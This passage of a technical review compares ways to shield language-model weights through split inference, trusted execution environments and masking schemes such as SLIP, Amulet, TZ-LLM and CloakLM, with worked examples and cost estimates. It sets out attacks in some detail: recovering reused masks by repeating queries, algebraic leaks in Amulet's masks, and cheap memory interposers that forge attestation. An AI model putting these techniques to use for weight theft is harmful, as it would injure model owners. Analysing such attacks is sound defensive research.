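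Suppose *W* has 10, 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the server keeps the two largest components. The input is (1, 1, 1), the prime is 11 and the noise is (4, 7, 5). The server computes (10, 6, 0) and sends the device the input plus the noise, (5, 8, 6). The device multiplies the last number by 2 to get 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and returns (0, 0, 1). The server subtracts 2 × 5 = 10 from the 1 to get −9, whose remainder is 2. Adding the two parts gives the correct output, (10, 6, 2).

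The researchers used experiments on GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama2-7B to help choose what to hide. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For some types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components in a single layer raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. Skipping whole layers did the most damage near the input, and somewhat less near the output. SLIP therefore splits every matrix in some of the first and last layers and leaves the other layers entirely on the device.

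### What the proofs cover

*SLIP* proves that a uniformly random mask makes the messages independent of the activations they hide. For the weights on the device, its security proof assumes that the split is *safe*, meaning that an attacker who has those weights and can query the model does about as well as one who can only query it.

Jain and colleagues made this more precise in October 2025. They call a copy an ε-approximation if its expected loss is at most (1 + ε) times the original's. If the original's loss is 2 and ε is 0.1, the copy's loss can be at most 2.2. A split is safe if having the device's weights doesn't help anyone reach a noticeably smaller ε. Neither paper proves that any particular language model has a safe split. The 2024 paper states as a hypothesis that every language model has one.

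That hypothesis looks doubtful for a model fine-tuned from a public one, because the attacker can decompose the public model in the same way and use its largest components in place of the missing ones. If fine-tuning changed the example matrix from 9.9, 6.1 and 1.8 to 10, 6 and 2, the attacker gets 9.9 and 6.1 from the public model and already has the 2. SLIP's assumption is more plausible when the owner has published no closely related model.

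The 2024 proof also doesn't fully cover the design that leaves some layers whole. It accounts only for masked messages and the final answer, but when a split layer comes before an unsplit one, the device needs the true activation to continue, so the server sends it. The attacker therefore sees the exact input and output of each group of split layers and can train a replacement on them. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting every layer, but this needs far more round trips. Their theorems also cover only networks that alternate matrix products with non-linear steps. As with TEESlice, a prepared mask can't handle attention, so the server would presumably have to compute the attention products itself.

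### Whether the proof covers the noise

Real computers generate noise from a short random seed. *SLIP* extends its proof to cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient attacker can tell from true randomness. If the server uses such a generator and draws a new mask each time, the argument about the messages still holds.

The paper's estimate of the server's workload appears to assume a method that needs less computation. It builds each mask from 50 sampled noise vectors and counts the work of combining them, but not of multiplying a fresh mask by *W*_D. If the server reuses those 50 vectors, this is the precomputed-noise shortcut that Saini and colleagues broke, and neither version of the proof covers it. Their attack was demonstrated on a TransLinkGuard-style lock, but SLIP would have the same weakness. An attacker could send the same prompt about 51 times and subtract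 the masked activations from one another, which would leave only noise and reveal its 50 directions.

Fresh masks would fix this, but the server would have to compute *rW*_D for every token. In the configuration used for the cost estimate, 70 of the model's 224 matrices are split, so preparing the masks would take about 31% as much arithmetic as running the whole model. The server could do this when demand is low, but its share of the total work would still rise from the reported 1.5% to about a quarter.

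### How long SLIP would take

The published running time was calculated rather than measured. The calculation treats Llama 2 as a plain feed-forward network with 224 matrices of width 4,096, and assumes that 32 tokens are processed at once and that all seven matrices are split in each of ten layers. The device is a small Nvidia Jetson board, and the connection has a 35-millisecond delay and a bandwidth of 25 MB/s.

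| Part of the process | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Computing on the device | 150.34 ms |
| Computing on the server | 0.66 ms |
| Network | 71.31 ms |
| Total | 222.31 ms |

The network figure is much too low because it counts the 35-millisecond delay only once, although the server and device exchange data several times in each of the ten split layers. Matrices that take the same input can share an exchange, so each layer needs about four exchanges instead of seven. The ten layers together need about 40 exchanges, or about 1.4 seconds of waiting.

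The paper also gets the amount of data wrong. Its formula gives 4,096 × 32 × 141, or about 18.5 million numbers, but its results list 1.848 million. At four bytes each, 18.5 million numbers take about three seconds to transfer. The first token would take roughly four to six seconds, and each later one about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, depending on how many exchanges the matrices can share.

Splitting all 32 layers, as the more complete proof requires, would take about 128 exchanges per token. With the 40-millisecond round trip from the earlier example, that is 5.12 seconds per token. *SLIP* recommends splitting only a few layers when users need quick answers, and suggests splitting more for work such as summarising or indexing documents, where delay matters less. A TEE on the device would also remove most of the network delay, but the attacker could again have physical access to the chip.

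### Tests against substitute models

In SLIP's recovery test, the attacker tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by training LoRA adapters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. After ten passes through the data, splits that left between 92% and 97.5% of the model on the device still resisted recovery. Exposing more of the model made recovery easier.

The attacker in this test was weaker than the one in the threat model, who can also query the protected model and record the activations that reach the device. A rank-50 adapter can represent the 50 missing rank-1 components exactly, so an attacker only has to find the right values. The true inputs and outputs of the split layers would help a lot with that.

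Few later studies test splitting a model between device and server to protect its weights. The 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues contains proofs but no new experiments. The closest substitute-model tests are of SOLID, described earlier, in which Huang and colleagues hid a few layers near the input in secure hardware on the customer's premises. A server could hold those layers instead. It would turn each new token into an activation and send that to the device, and the device would then run the rest of the model. Each token would need only one crossing from server to device.

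SOLID's strong results should carry over to a server because the attacker sees the same data. Their main limitation, that the attacker started from random weights instead of a public parent model, should carry over too.

STIP is designed for a developer that rents an outside cloud to run its model. It is meant to hide the weights from the cloud and users' text from both companies. The developer reorders the rows and columns of every matrix and gives users the orderings they need to prepare their input and read the output. A TEE in the cloud performs four simple operations to hinder copying. Yuan and colleagues report that the system resisted extraction and fine-tuning attacks. In a three-month trial with a 70-billion-parameter model, it increased response time by 12%.

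Reordering the rows scrambles the entries that ArrowMatch compares, which should stop the attack in its original form. However, STIP still relies on permutation and scaling, and its designers fine-tuned open models for their own services. An attack adapted to both reorderings would therefore be a more convincing test.

### Protecting the weights or the user's text

Most research on split inference tries to protect the user from the server. The usual design puts a small first segment on the device and the rest of the model on the server, so the raw text never leaves the device. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) mentions protecting the weights as one advantage of this design, but it is about how much of the text the server can reconstruct. In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the secret weights include an adapter on the user's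 device and must be kept from the cloud.

Protecting the weights and keeping the user's raw text off the server are reasonably compatible if the provider runs most of the model. The device then holds only a few layers, which are of limited use to a thief. The two aims conflict when the provider wants the device to run most of the model. SOLID's results support keeping the first layers on the server, but the server then receives the user's text. Keeping the last layers there instead avoids sending the raw text, but in SOLID's tests, hiding only the last layer gave the weights little protection.

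A compromise is to keep a few middle layers on the server and run the first and last layers on the device. Judging by SOLID's tests, the device could run perhaps the first ten layers of Llama2-7B, but Phi-2's first layers would have to stay on the server.

Even for Llama2-7B, the compromise may protect the text poorly. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact input from a model's activations if the attacker knows the weights. The paper's defence depends on the cloud not having the first layers or any fine-tuning applied to them, but a provider protecting its own model has those weights, including the ones it shipped to the device. Running more layers locally makes simpler reconstruction attacks less accurate, but the provider still knows the weights.

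SLIP does not hide the input text, which both the server and the device receive. It would therefore not suit the hospitals that SOLID is meant for, because they are not allowed to send patient data outside.

*SpliTEE* (2026) treats protecting the weights and protecting the prompt as competing goals. It runs the whole model on the provider's machines, which keeps the weights from the user, and protects the prompt with a TEE on the server that even the provider is not supposed to be able to read. The user's device does almost none of the computing.

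## What the split costs in time and memory

A TEE on the customer's device avoids the network delay of a remote server, but each transfer of data between the TEE and the rest of the device still takes time. The TEE also has little memory, so a design that seems workable in theory may spend most of its time moving data in and out.

### Timing one protected layer

Zhou and colleagues timed each step of masked multiplication for one transformer layer of BERT-Base protected by ArrowCloak.

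| Step | Attention | Feed-forward | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 24.15 ms | 42.36 ms | 66.51 ms | 7.2% |
| GPU computation | 5.54 ms | 0.60 ms | 6.14 ms | 0.7% |
| Transfer | 250.99 ms | 138.63 ms | 389.62 ms | 42.2% |
| Restoring | 313.92 ms | 146.63 ms | 460.55 ms | 49.9% |

The whole layer took 922.81 ms, and an infinitely fast GPU would have saved less than 1% of that. The number and size of transfers between the TEE and the GPU can therefore matter more than the arithmetic. The attention part has half as many weights as the feed-forward part but took 1.8 times as long, probably because it transfers more data. With 768 tokens and 12 attention heads, comparing each token with every other produces about 7.1 million scores. The TEE has to receive them, apply a non-linear step and send them back.

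These times come from a prototype that ran Python inside the enclave and exchanged data with the GPU through sockets, which programs normally use for network messages. If each number takes 4 bytes, the feed-forward part moves about 23.6 MB in 139 ms, or roughly 170 MB per second. At the 1 GB per second that CoreGuard gives for TrustZone, the same transfer would take 24 ms.

A better implementation would be much faster, but the GPU's share of the running time would probably stay small. Restoring took 40.7% of ArrowCloak's running time in its designers' tests, according to Huang and colleagues' survey of AI on mobile devices. The GPU also took only a small share of TEESlice's running time.

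### What happens at a crossing

At each crossing between the normal and secure worlds, the processor stops the program in one, saves its state and starts the program in the other. The GPU usually has to wait, because its next multiplication depends on the TEE's result. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the same problem on microcontrollers, where splitting a model into many small pieces protects more of it but stalls the computation at every crossing.

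The TEE then copies the data between shared memory and its own. Copying takes longer for larger data, such as the activations from a long prompt, while the delay from switching worlds is roughly fixed. When a model generates one token at a time, each activation vector is only a few kilobytes, so the fixed delay matters more.

If the TEE stores encrypted model data in ordinary memory or on disk, it has to decrypt the data before each use, which adds work. Sun and colleagues list decryption among the reasons Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the TEE, was slower than TensorShield. TensorShield was also faster than GroupCover because it computes some of its secret tensors inside the TEE, where they don't need masking.

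When an SGX enclave runs out of protected memory, the system uses *paging*: it encrypts a block of that memory, moves it out and brings another in. Paging works poorly for neural networks because they use their layers in the same order for every input. For example, when Tramèr and Boneh ran VGG16 in an enclave, the enclave had to reload at least 372 MB for each new image.

Masks can account for a fairly small part of the total running time. *SpliTEE*, which masks prompts rather than weights, reports times for Llama-3.2-3B on a machine with Intel TDX and a GPU. Running the whole model inside TDX took 14 times as long as on the unprotected GPU. Splitting the model without masks roughly halved that time. Adding masks the TEE had prepared in advance raised the split model's time by 8% to 9%, to 8.4 times that of the unprotected GPU.

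Some of the remaining overhead comes from computation rather than crossings, because the TEE still multiplied by one of the large feed-forward matrices itself. Masking that matrix's input would have required much more stored noise and caused large rounding errors.

### How much secure memory there is

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 2 GB at 16 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. A model with 8 billion needs 16 GB at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. The table shows how much of each model would fit in secure memory if it held only weights.

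| TEE | Secure memory | 1 billion, 4 bits | 1 billion, 16 bits | 8 billion, 4 bits | 8 billion, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone on a microcontroller | Tens of kilobytes | Under 0.02% | Under 0.005% | Under 0.003% | Under 0.001% |
| TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi 3B, default | 30 MB | 6% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| The same, reconfigured | 250 MB | 50% | 13% | 6% | 1.6% |
| SGX on older desktops and laptops | 128 MB | 26% | 6% | 3% | 0.8% |

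Server TEEs are far larger. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) fitted the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, into a TEE on server processors.

The usable share is smaller than the table suggests, because the TEE also needs room for activations, keys and the software that runs the model. On a microcontroller, that software alone can be a burden. It also adds code that must be free of security flaws.

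A manufacturer could set aside more secure memory at start-up, but other apps then couldn't use that memory even when no model is running. Growing the secure area on demand avoids this but delays the first answer, as Wang and colleagues found when they designed TZ-LLM.

### Loading one layer at a time

A system can also fit a large model into a small TEE by keeping the layers encrypted outside it and loading each one when needed. In *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a Raspberry Pi 3B running OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. They trained a three-layer network on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, in ten passes with batches of 100. Their memory figures exclude the images.

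| Setting | Time | Average memory | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | 352 s | – | – |
| TEE, all three layers loaded | 400 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| TEE, up to two layers loaded | 8,410 s | 2.00 MB | 4.51 MB |
| TEE, one layer loaded | 5,972 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

The TEE itself slowed training by only 13%, and the researchers suspect a power-saving setting caused this. Loading one layer at a time made training another 15 times slower. With batches of 50 and up to two layers loaded, the slowdown reached a factor of 31. Loading two layers was slower than loading one because the program swapped layers unnecessarily.

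Unloading layers reduced average memory use by 38% but raised the peak by 39%. Each transfer needs a temporary buffer at least as large as the layer, so the TEE briefly holds two copies. The first layer also contains about 95% of this network's weights, which leaves little to save by unloading the others. Keeping all layers loaded and using batches of 50 worked better. This lowered the average to 1.98 MB and the peak to 2.26 MB, and added less than 2% to the training time.

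The slowdown would probably be smaller for a trained model that only answers queries, because its weights don't change. During training, the TEE had to write each updated layer back to storage, and writing was much slower than reading. The network's roughly 52,500 weights would also have fitted in the TEE's default memory many times over. A larger model with layers of similar size would save more memory.

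### Comparing the reported overheads

The table lists running times relative to whatever baseline each paper used, so a number below 1 means the design was faster.

| Design | Hardware | Model | Baseline | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Desktop processor with SGX, GPU | VGG16 | Whole model in the enclave | 0.08 |
| TensorShield | HiKey960 phone-processor board | ResNet18 | Whole model in the TEE | 0.41 |
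| ArrowCloak | Desktop with SGX, GPU | Transformers up to GPT2-XL | Slalom | 1.42–1.50 |
| ShadowNet | Board with a phone processor | Five image models | Unprotected model | 1.6–2.6 |
| TEESlice | Desktop with SGX, GPU | ResNet18 | Unprotected model | 6.2 |
| SpliTEE | Machine with TDX, GPU | Llama-3.2-3B | Unprotected model on the GPU | 8.4 |
| Amulet | Laptop with SGX, GPU | ResNet-18 to GPT-2 XL | Unprotected model on the GPU | 2.8–4.8 |
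| Whole model in a TEE, tested by Chrapek and colleagues | Server with SGX or TDX | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Same processor without the TEE | Under 1.2 |

These ratios can't be ranked, mainly because the baselines differ. Slalom has the lowest number in the table, but *Amulet* reports that it is 14 times slower than an unprotected ResNet-18. Running a whole model in TDX takes less than 20% longer than running it on the same processor without TDX, but 14 times as long as running it on a GPU in the SpliTEE experiments. A faster GPU makes any split look worse against an unprotected model, even if the split hasn't changed.

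The designs also protect different things. Slalom and SpliTEE leave the weights readable, and attackers have recovered the weights protected by ArrowCloak. Most of the timings also exclude preparation. Preparation can decide whether a design is practical, as the slow generation of fresh noise for LLaMA-3 8B showed.

Testing several designs on one machine avoids some of these problems but can introduce others. In the Amulet paper's tests, Amulet was two to three times as fast as TEESlice and TSQP. However, the tests replaced the small-integer arithmetic that TSQP relies on for speed with ordinary decimal arithmetic, so that every design did the same calculations.

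### How Amulet crosses the boundary only twice

Most masking schemes return to the TEE at every non-linear step. Amulet, published in December 2025, keeps the data masked throughout the model. The TEE masks the input and restores the output, and the GPU does everything in between.

Amulet hides each weight matrix *W* between two secret mixing matrices and hides the data *X* in a matching way:

(*PXQ*₀)(*Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁) = *P*(*XW*)*Q*₁

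*Q*₀ and its inverse cancel, so the GPU gets the correct product under a new mask, and the next layer's weights are already set up for input masked that way. In the small example used for the other masks, *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the input (1, 2) should give (2, 7). Let *P* be the number 2, *Q*₀ have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and *Q*₁ have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The GPU receives the input (2, 6) and weights with the rows (0, −2) and (3, 3), and computes (18, 14). The TEE could halve this to (9, 7) and subtract the second number from the first to get (2, 7). If there is another layer, (18, 14) goes straight into it.

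ReLU gives the wrong answer on mixed numbers, so the TEE prepares matrices that let the GPU turn the mixing into a shuffle. Each number becomes several copies, each multiplied by a random positive factor, and all the copies end up in a secret order.

If the numbers are 5 and −3 and the factors are 2 and 0.5, the GPU might receive −1.5, 10, −6 and 2.5. ReLU turns these into 0, 10, 0 and 2.5, and undoing the shuffle and the factors gives the correct outputs, 5 and 0. The method adds four matrix multiplications per ReLU step, but they run on the GPU. Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times as fast as sending the numbers to the TEE, although the speedup shrank as the inputs grew.

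Amulet was tested on a laptop with an older version of SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super. GPT-2 models took about 2.9 times as long as without protection, whatever their size, and ResNet models took at most 4.8 times as long. Amulet was eight to nine times as fast as running a whole image model in the enclave, and it did not change the predicted categories.

The speed comes partly from using more ordinary memory, because each non-linear step adds several large matrices. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB, but ResNet-152 tripled from 223 to 677 MB.

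The tests used GPT-2 to classify film reviews, which takes a single pass through the model. If the model were generating text, the TEE would have to unmask the output after every token before the model could continue. Amulet would then need two crossings per token, which is still far fewer than two or more per layer.

### What Amulet's masks must withstand

Amulet's masks must withstand unlimited queries and comparison with a public parent model. The TEE changes the input masks for each query, but *Q*₀, *Q*₁ and the other matrices that hide the weights stay the same.

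The formulas published in *Amulet* don't appear to support its claimed proof that everything visible to the GPU carries zero information about the weights. In the ReLU example, half of the numbers visible to the GPU are positive, which reveals that half of the true numbers are too. The shuffled copies also come in pairs in a 4 to 1 ratio, so an observer could match them up and learn the true values except for their order and overall scale.

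Attention seems to leak information about the weights themselves. For each attention head, the device stores a masked value matrix, *N*⁻¹*VS*, and the matching part of the masked output projection, *S*⁻¹*ON*. Anyone can multiply the two:

(*N*⁻¹*VS*)(*S*⁻¹*ON*) = *N*⁻¹(*VO*)*N*

The secret *S* disappears, and the remaining disguise does not change the sum of the diagonal entries. If *VO* has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *N* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the result has the rows (2, −3) and (0, 5). The diagonal still adds up to 7, so the attacker learns a fact about the private weights.

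An attacker with the public parent model might be able to recover *N* itself. The parent provides a close approximation of *VO* for every head, and all the heads in a layer share the same *N*. In BERT-Base, with 12 heads, this gives 12 linear equations for each unknown number in *N*. Fine-tuning makes those equations slightly wrong, so the attack would need testing. The paper's security experiments compare the statistics of masked and original weights but do not include an attempt to steal a model.

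### Preparation and energy

Some preparation is needed only once. Amulet took 0.07 seconds to mask ResNet-18 and 4.5 seconds to mask the smallest GPT-2, and the provider's server could do this instead of the device. TEESlice's retraining and TensorShield's device timings, described earlier, are also needed only once for each model or type of device.

Amulet must prepare new random matrices for every inference, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for GPT-2. The device can do this while idle, but a 200-token reply could need more than two minutes of preparation if each token required as much as one GPT-2 classification test.

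Schemes that change their weight masks face a similar problem, since the TEE has to rewrite every masked matrix. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, just sending the new weights out of the TEE at 1 GB per second would take 16 seconds.

Energy measurements are scarce. For TEE-based defences, the survey by Huang and colleagues lists overheads in time and preparation but not in energy. It gives power figures only for a specialised hardware design by Mohseni and colleagues, which reduced power use by 79%, presumably compared with earlier protection hardware. Running time is only a rough guide to energy use, because a waiting GPU uses less power than a busy one. A provider concerned about battery life would have to measure the whole device's energy use, including what it uses to prepare masks while idle.

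## Whether splitting can protect large language models and frontier weights

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger than the models in most splitting experiments, and companies usually train them from scratch instead of fine-tuning someone else's weights. Both differences affect how well splitting can protect them.

Frontier models are too large for phones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American model with downloadable weights. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to the TZ-LLM paper by Wang and colleagues, so a phone couldn't hold even the offloaded part of such a model. A customer who wants frontier weights on its own hardware needs a data centre. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes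 private deployments of language models, in environments that the customer controls or audits, as common in finance, healthcare and government.

### Which findings carry over

If a company trains a model from scratch and never releases a related version, attackers have no public model with similar weights. They can't use such weights to fill in the layers hidden from them, and the ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio attacks have nothing to match the masked columns against.

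Collapse might partly work without a parent, because it needs the parent only after it has stripped the low-rank masks. The attacker would still have to work out which column feeds which row of the next matrix, which could be hard but is a smaller problem than recovering the weights from scratch.

Saini and colleagues' attack on reused noise does not require a parent model. They tested it at the dimensions of a 405-billion-parameter model. An attacker also doesn't need a parent model to solve for a layer from its recorded inputs and outputs, if a scheme leaves both readable.

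A model trained from scratch also lacks the public backbone needed for TEESlice, which has the best evidence of any defence that hides layers. A company could build slices on a competitor's open model instead, but its own weights would then go unused.

The experiments with SOLID fit a frontier model better, because their attacker had to start from random weights. SOLID hid 2.5% of Llama2-70B. The same share of a 1.1-trillion-parameter model is 27.5 billion parameters, or 55 GB at 16 bits, which a server TEE could hold. It is much less clear whether hiding 2.5% would be enough. Someone able to run a stolen frontier model could probably use far more than SOLID's 51,000 training examples, and could record the activations that cross the boundary. Ergo is also a *mixture of experts* model, which means it uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for each token, and none of the models in SOLID's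 tests had this design.

### Imitating the answers

No split stops a customer from training another model on the protected model's answers, a method called *distillation*. A survey of model services by Zhou and colleagues lists model extraction among the typical aims of a user who sees only text.

Query limits are harder to set for large language models than for a phone app, because a bank or a hospital might send millions of legitimate requests. A cap low enough to stop distillation could also block the customer's ordinary work.

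It is less certain how much of a frontier model's ability a thief could copy this way, because the target in Liu and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, had only 70 billion parameters.

### What a thief gains over a free download

Stealing a model is only worthwhile if it is better than one the thief could download legally. Raschka measured that difference in days, using an index of benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

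Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. On a general index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

By these figures, someone who steals a newly released closed model gets a lead over open models of about three months in general ability, and perhaps twice that in cybersecurity. The gap also suggests how long a defence has to last. If a split held out for six months and the gap stayed the same, open models would by then have caught up with the model it protected. The masks that researchers have broken would not last nearly that long, since some attacks on them take only seconds or hours.

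Three months may still be worth a lot to a competitor, and an overall index may not show that open models lack a particular skill. The figures also cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who stole an unreleased model could gain a longer lead.

### Running the whole model inside a phone's TEE

Researchers started splitting models because the TEE had no accelerator and little memory. If the TEE could use an accelerator and more memory when needed, a provider could put the whole model inside it and have no exposed weights to disguise. Frontier models won't fit on a phone, but models with a few billion parameters will.

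TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, does this with Arm TrustZone. They first measured a system without any special design, running an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B on a 512-token prompt. It took 11.6 seconds to begin computing: 2.3 seconds to start the software, a little over four seconds each to set aside secure memory and to read the weights from storage, and 0.9 seconds for decryption. The main processor then took 165 seconds to process the prompt.

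The board's neural processing unit (NPU) handles prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor, which would cut the 165 seconds to about 13. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference when they built FlexServe, with 30.06 seconds on the main processor and 1.94 on the NPU. With the NPU, the 11.6-second start becomes nearly half of the total wait, so TZ-LLM has to address both the slow computation and the slow start.

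TZ-LLM shortens startup with *pipelined restoration*. A language model always uses its weights in the same order, so the system can predict which ones it will need next. While the NPU computes with one layer, the main processor sets aside memory for later layers, reads their weights and decrypts them. If several of these jobs compete for the processor, TZ-LLM runs the one that would delay the computation soonest. When the model finishes, the system releases the memory from the last layers first, and it can keep the earliest layers in place if the phone has enough memory. The next answer can then start at once while the rest of the model loads.

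The TEE has to share the NPU with other apps, which use it for tasks such as improving photos. Each world could have its own full NPU driver, the software that operates the chip. This would be the simplest solution, but the driver has about 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a security flaw, and handing the NPU from one driver to the other takes 32 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues instead leave the full driver in the normal world, where it schedules jobs and controls the chip's speed, and add a driver of about 1,000 lines to the TEE. When a secure job reaches the front of the queue, the normal driver signals the small one to take over. The small driver changes TrustZone's settings so that the NPU belongs to the TEE, and then runs the job.

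On a development board with a Rockchip processor, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token than the same model in the normal world, depending on the model and the test. It generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These overheads are far lower than those of most splits, but the normal-world version also used pipelined restoration. An unprotected app that kept its model in memory would skip the loading and start faster than either.

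Running the whole model inside the TEE also avoids a practical problem with masks. Wang and colleagues point out that most masking schemes don't work with quantised weights, which phones rely on to save memory. TSQP works with them, but only after extra training. TZ-LLM runs quantised models without changing them.

The design still depends on the phone's hardware being secure. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, along with side channels. An owner who could tap the memory chips might read the entire model. If the model were split on the same phone, this attack would reveal the shielded part or the keys, so splitting is no safer against it.

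### A virtual machine instead of TrustZone

*ASGARD* (2025) protects whole models with virtualisation. A small program called a *hypervisor* runs beneath the phone's operating system and isolates virtual machines from each other, so the model can run in one that the operating system can't read. ASGARD gives this protected machine direct, secure access to the NPU. It also removes unneeded code from the trusted software and groups the model's operations so the computation leaves the TEE less often.

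ASGARD runs on a commercially available Android platform with a Rockchip chip and needs no changes to Rockchip's or Arm's software. The reported slowdown is close to zero.

But a virtual machine can slow the phone's other apps, which a test of the model's own speed wouldn't show. Wang and colleagues considered this kind of memory protection for TZ-LLM and tested its effect on ordinary tasks, such as compressing files and editing photos. Performance fell by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%, because the processor must look up every address in two sets of tables. They chose TrustZone instead, which slows other apps only while it sets aside memory.

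### Server GPUs with a protected mode

The data-centre equivalent of TZ-LLM is Nvidia's *confidential computing* mode, available on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It extends a protected virtual machine on the main processor to include the GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that this mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections. The cloud company's software can't read what the GPU is doing.

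Even in this mode, the GPU's memory holds the weights unencrypted, because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. Access rules stop other software from reading the weights, but someone who could physically probe the memory or bypass the GPU's firmware might still recover them.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 10% to 20% added delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput in confidential mode, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it could without protection. An operator who planned only for the average loss might run out of capacity at busy times.

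Frontier models also need many GPUs. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with 1.1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would need at least 14 H100s for its weights alone. All of those GPUs and the connections between them must be inside the protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested seven models on one server with eight B200 GPUs but left out transfers between servers, which it describes as structurally harder in confidential computing mode. Nvidia's largest protected system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, covers a full rack. Traffic between racks travels over ordinary networks that the mode doesn't encrypt, and Jain and colleagues note that a single unprotected machine in the group breaks the guarantee.

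Even so, this arrangement suits frontier weights better than a split does. Its 10% to 20% delay is much smaller than that of most masking schemes, and the customer's software never has access to the weights, even in disguised form. However, the arrangement is vulnerable to a customer who can open the server.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Since 2025, researchers have shown that such a customer needs little money to carry out an attack. The attacks in the table all use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its socket.

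| Attack | Reported cost | Memory type | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Extracted sensitive data from protected servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Read a protected Intel virtual machine and forged its attestation |

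Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, an attack that the university described as needing only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to newer memory in *TEE.fail*. They note that earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment with tweezers and a soldering iron.

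TEE.fail exploits the fact that server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, which lets an observer recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The older SGX on home computers varied the result with each write, but it could protect at most 512 MB. Intel gave up that variation in server TEEs to protect up to 1 TB, which made room for large language models but also exposed the TEEs to this attack.

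The stolen attestation keys matter most to a provider that releases its weights only after attestation. With stolen Intel keys, Chuang and colleagues could sign valid attestations for software running outside any TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a valid attestation from a different computer while their own GPU ran unprotected. A customer who did the same could obtain the weights in readable form. Splitting the model would fail in the same way if the TEE received its secret layers or mask keys after the same check.

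DDRop instead uses an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain that server TEEs can check whether memory is properly encrypted but not whether it is up to date. On Intel TDX, they used this gap to switch another customer's protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. They could also make a machine running their own software pass as an approved one. The $159 excludes labour and development. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes.

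In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view, and that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked racks keep most people away from the machines. It is of little use to a provider that ships weights to a customer's own building. Some users of TEEs now also check where a server is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. For frontier weights, such a check would in effect limit deployment to data centres the provider trusts.

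Guarded buildings don't stop every attack, either. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. The attack redirects data inside the processor while the machine is setting up its protections, so some of them never take effect. A malicious hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge attestations.

### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, the June 2026 system by Jain and colleagues, addresses a narrower threat, in which the provider rents GPUs and trusts the software on its own server, but someone else in the data centre copies the GPU's memory or reads traffic on the PCIe bus. Programs that serve language models normally load the weights in order into long unbroken stretches of memory, so a copy is easy to interpret.

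CloakLM changes where the weights are stored but not their values. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across the GPU's memory in 2 MB blocks called *pages*. The GPU still finds the right pages through its address tables, so the model's answers don't change. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

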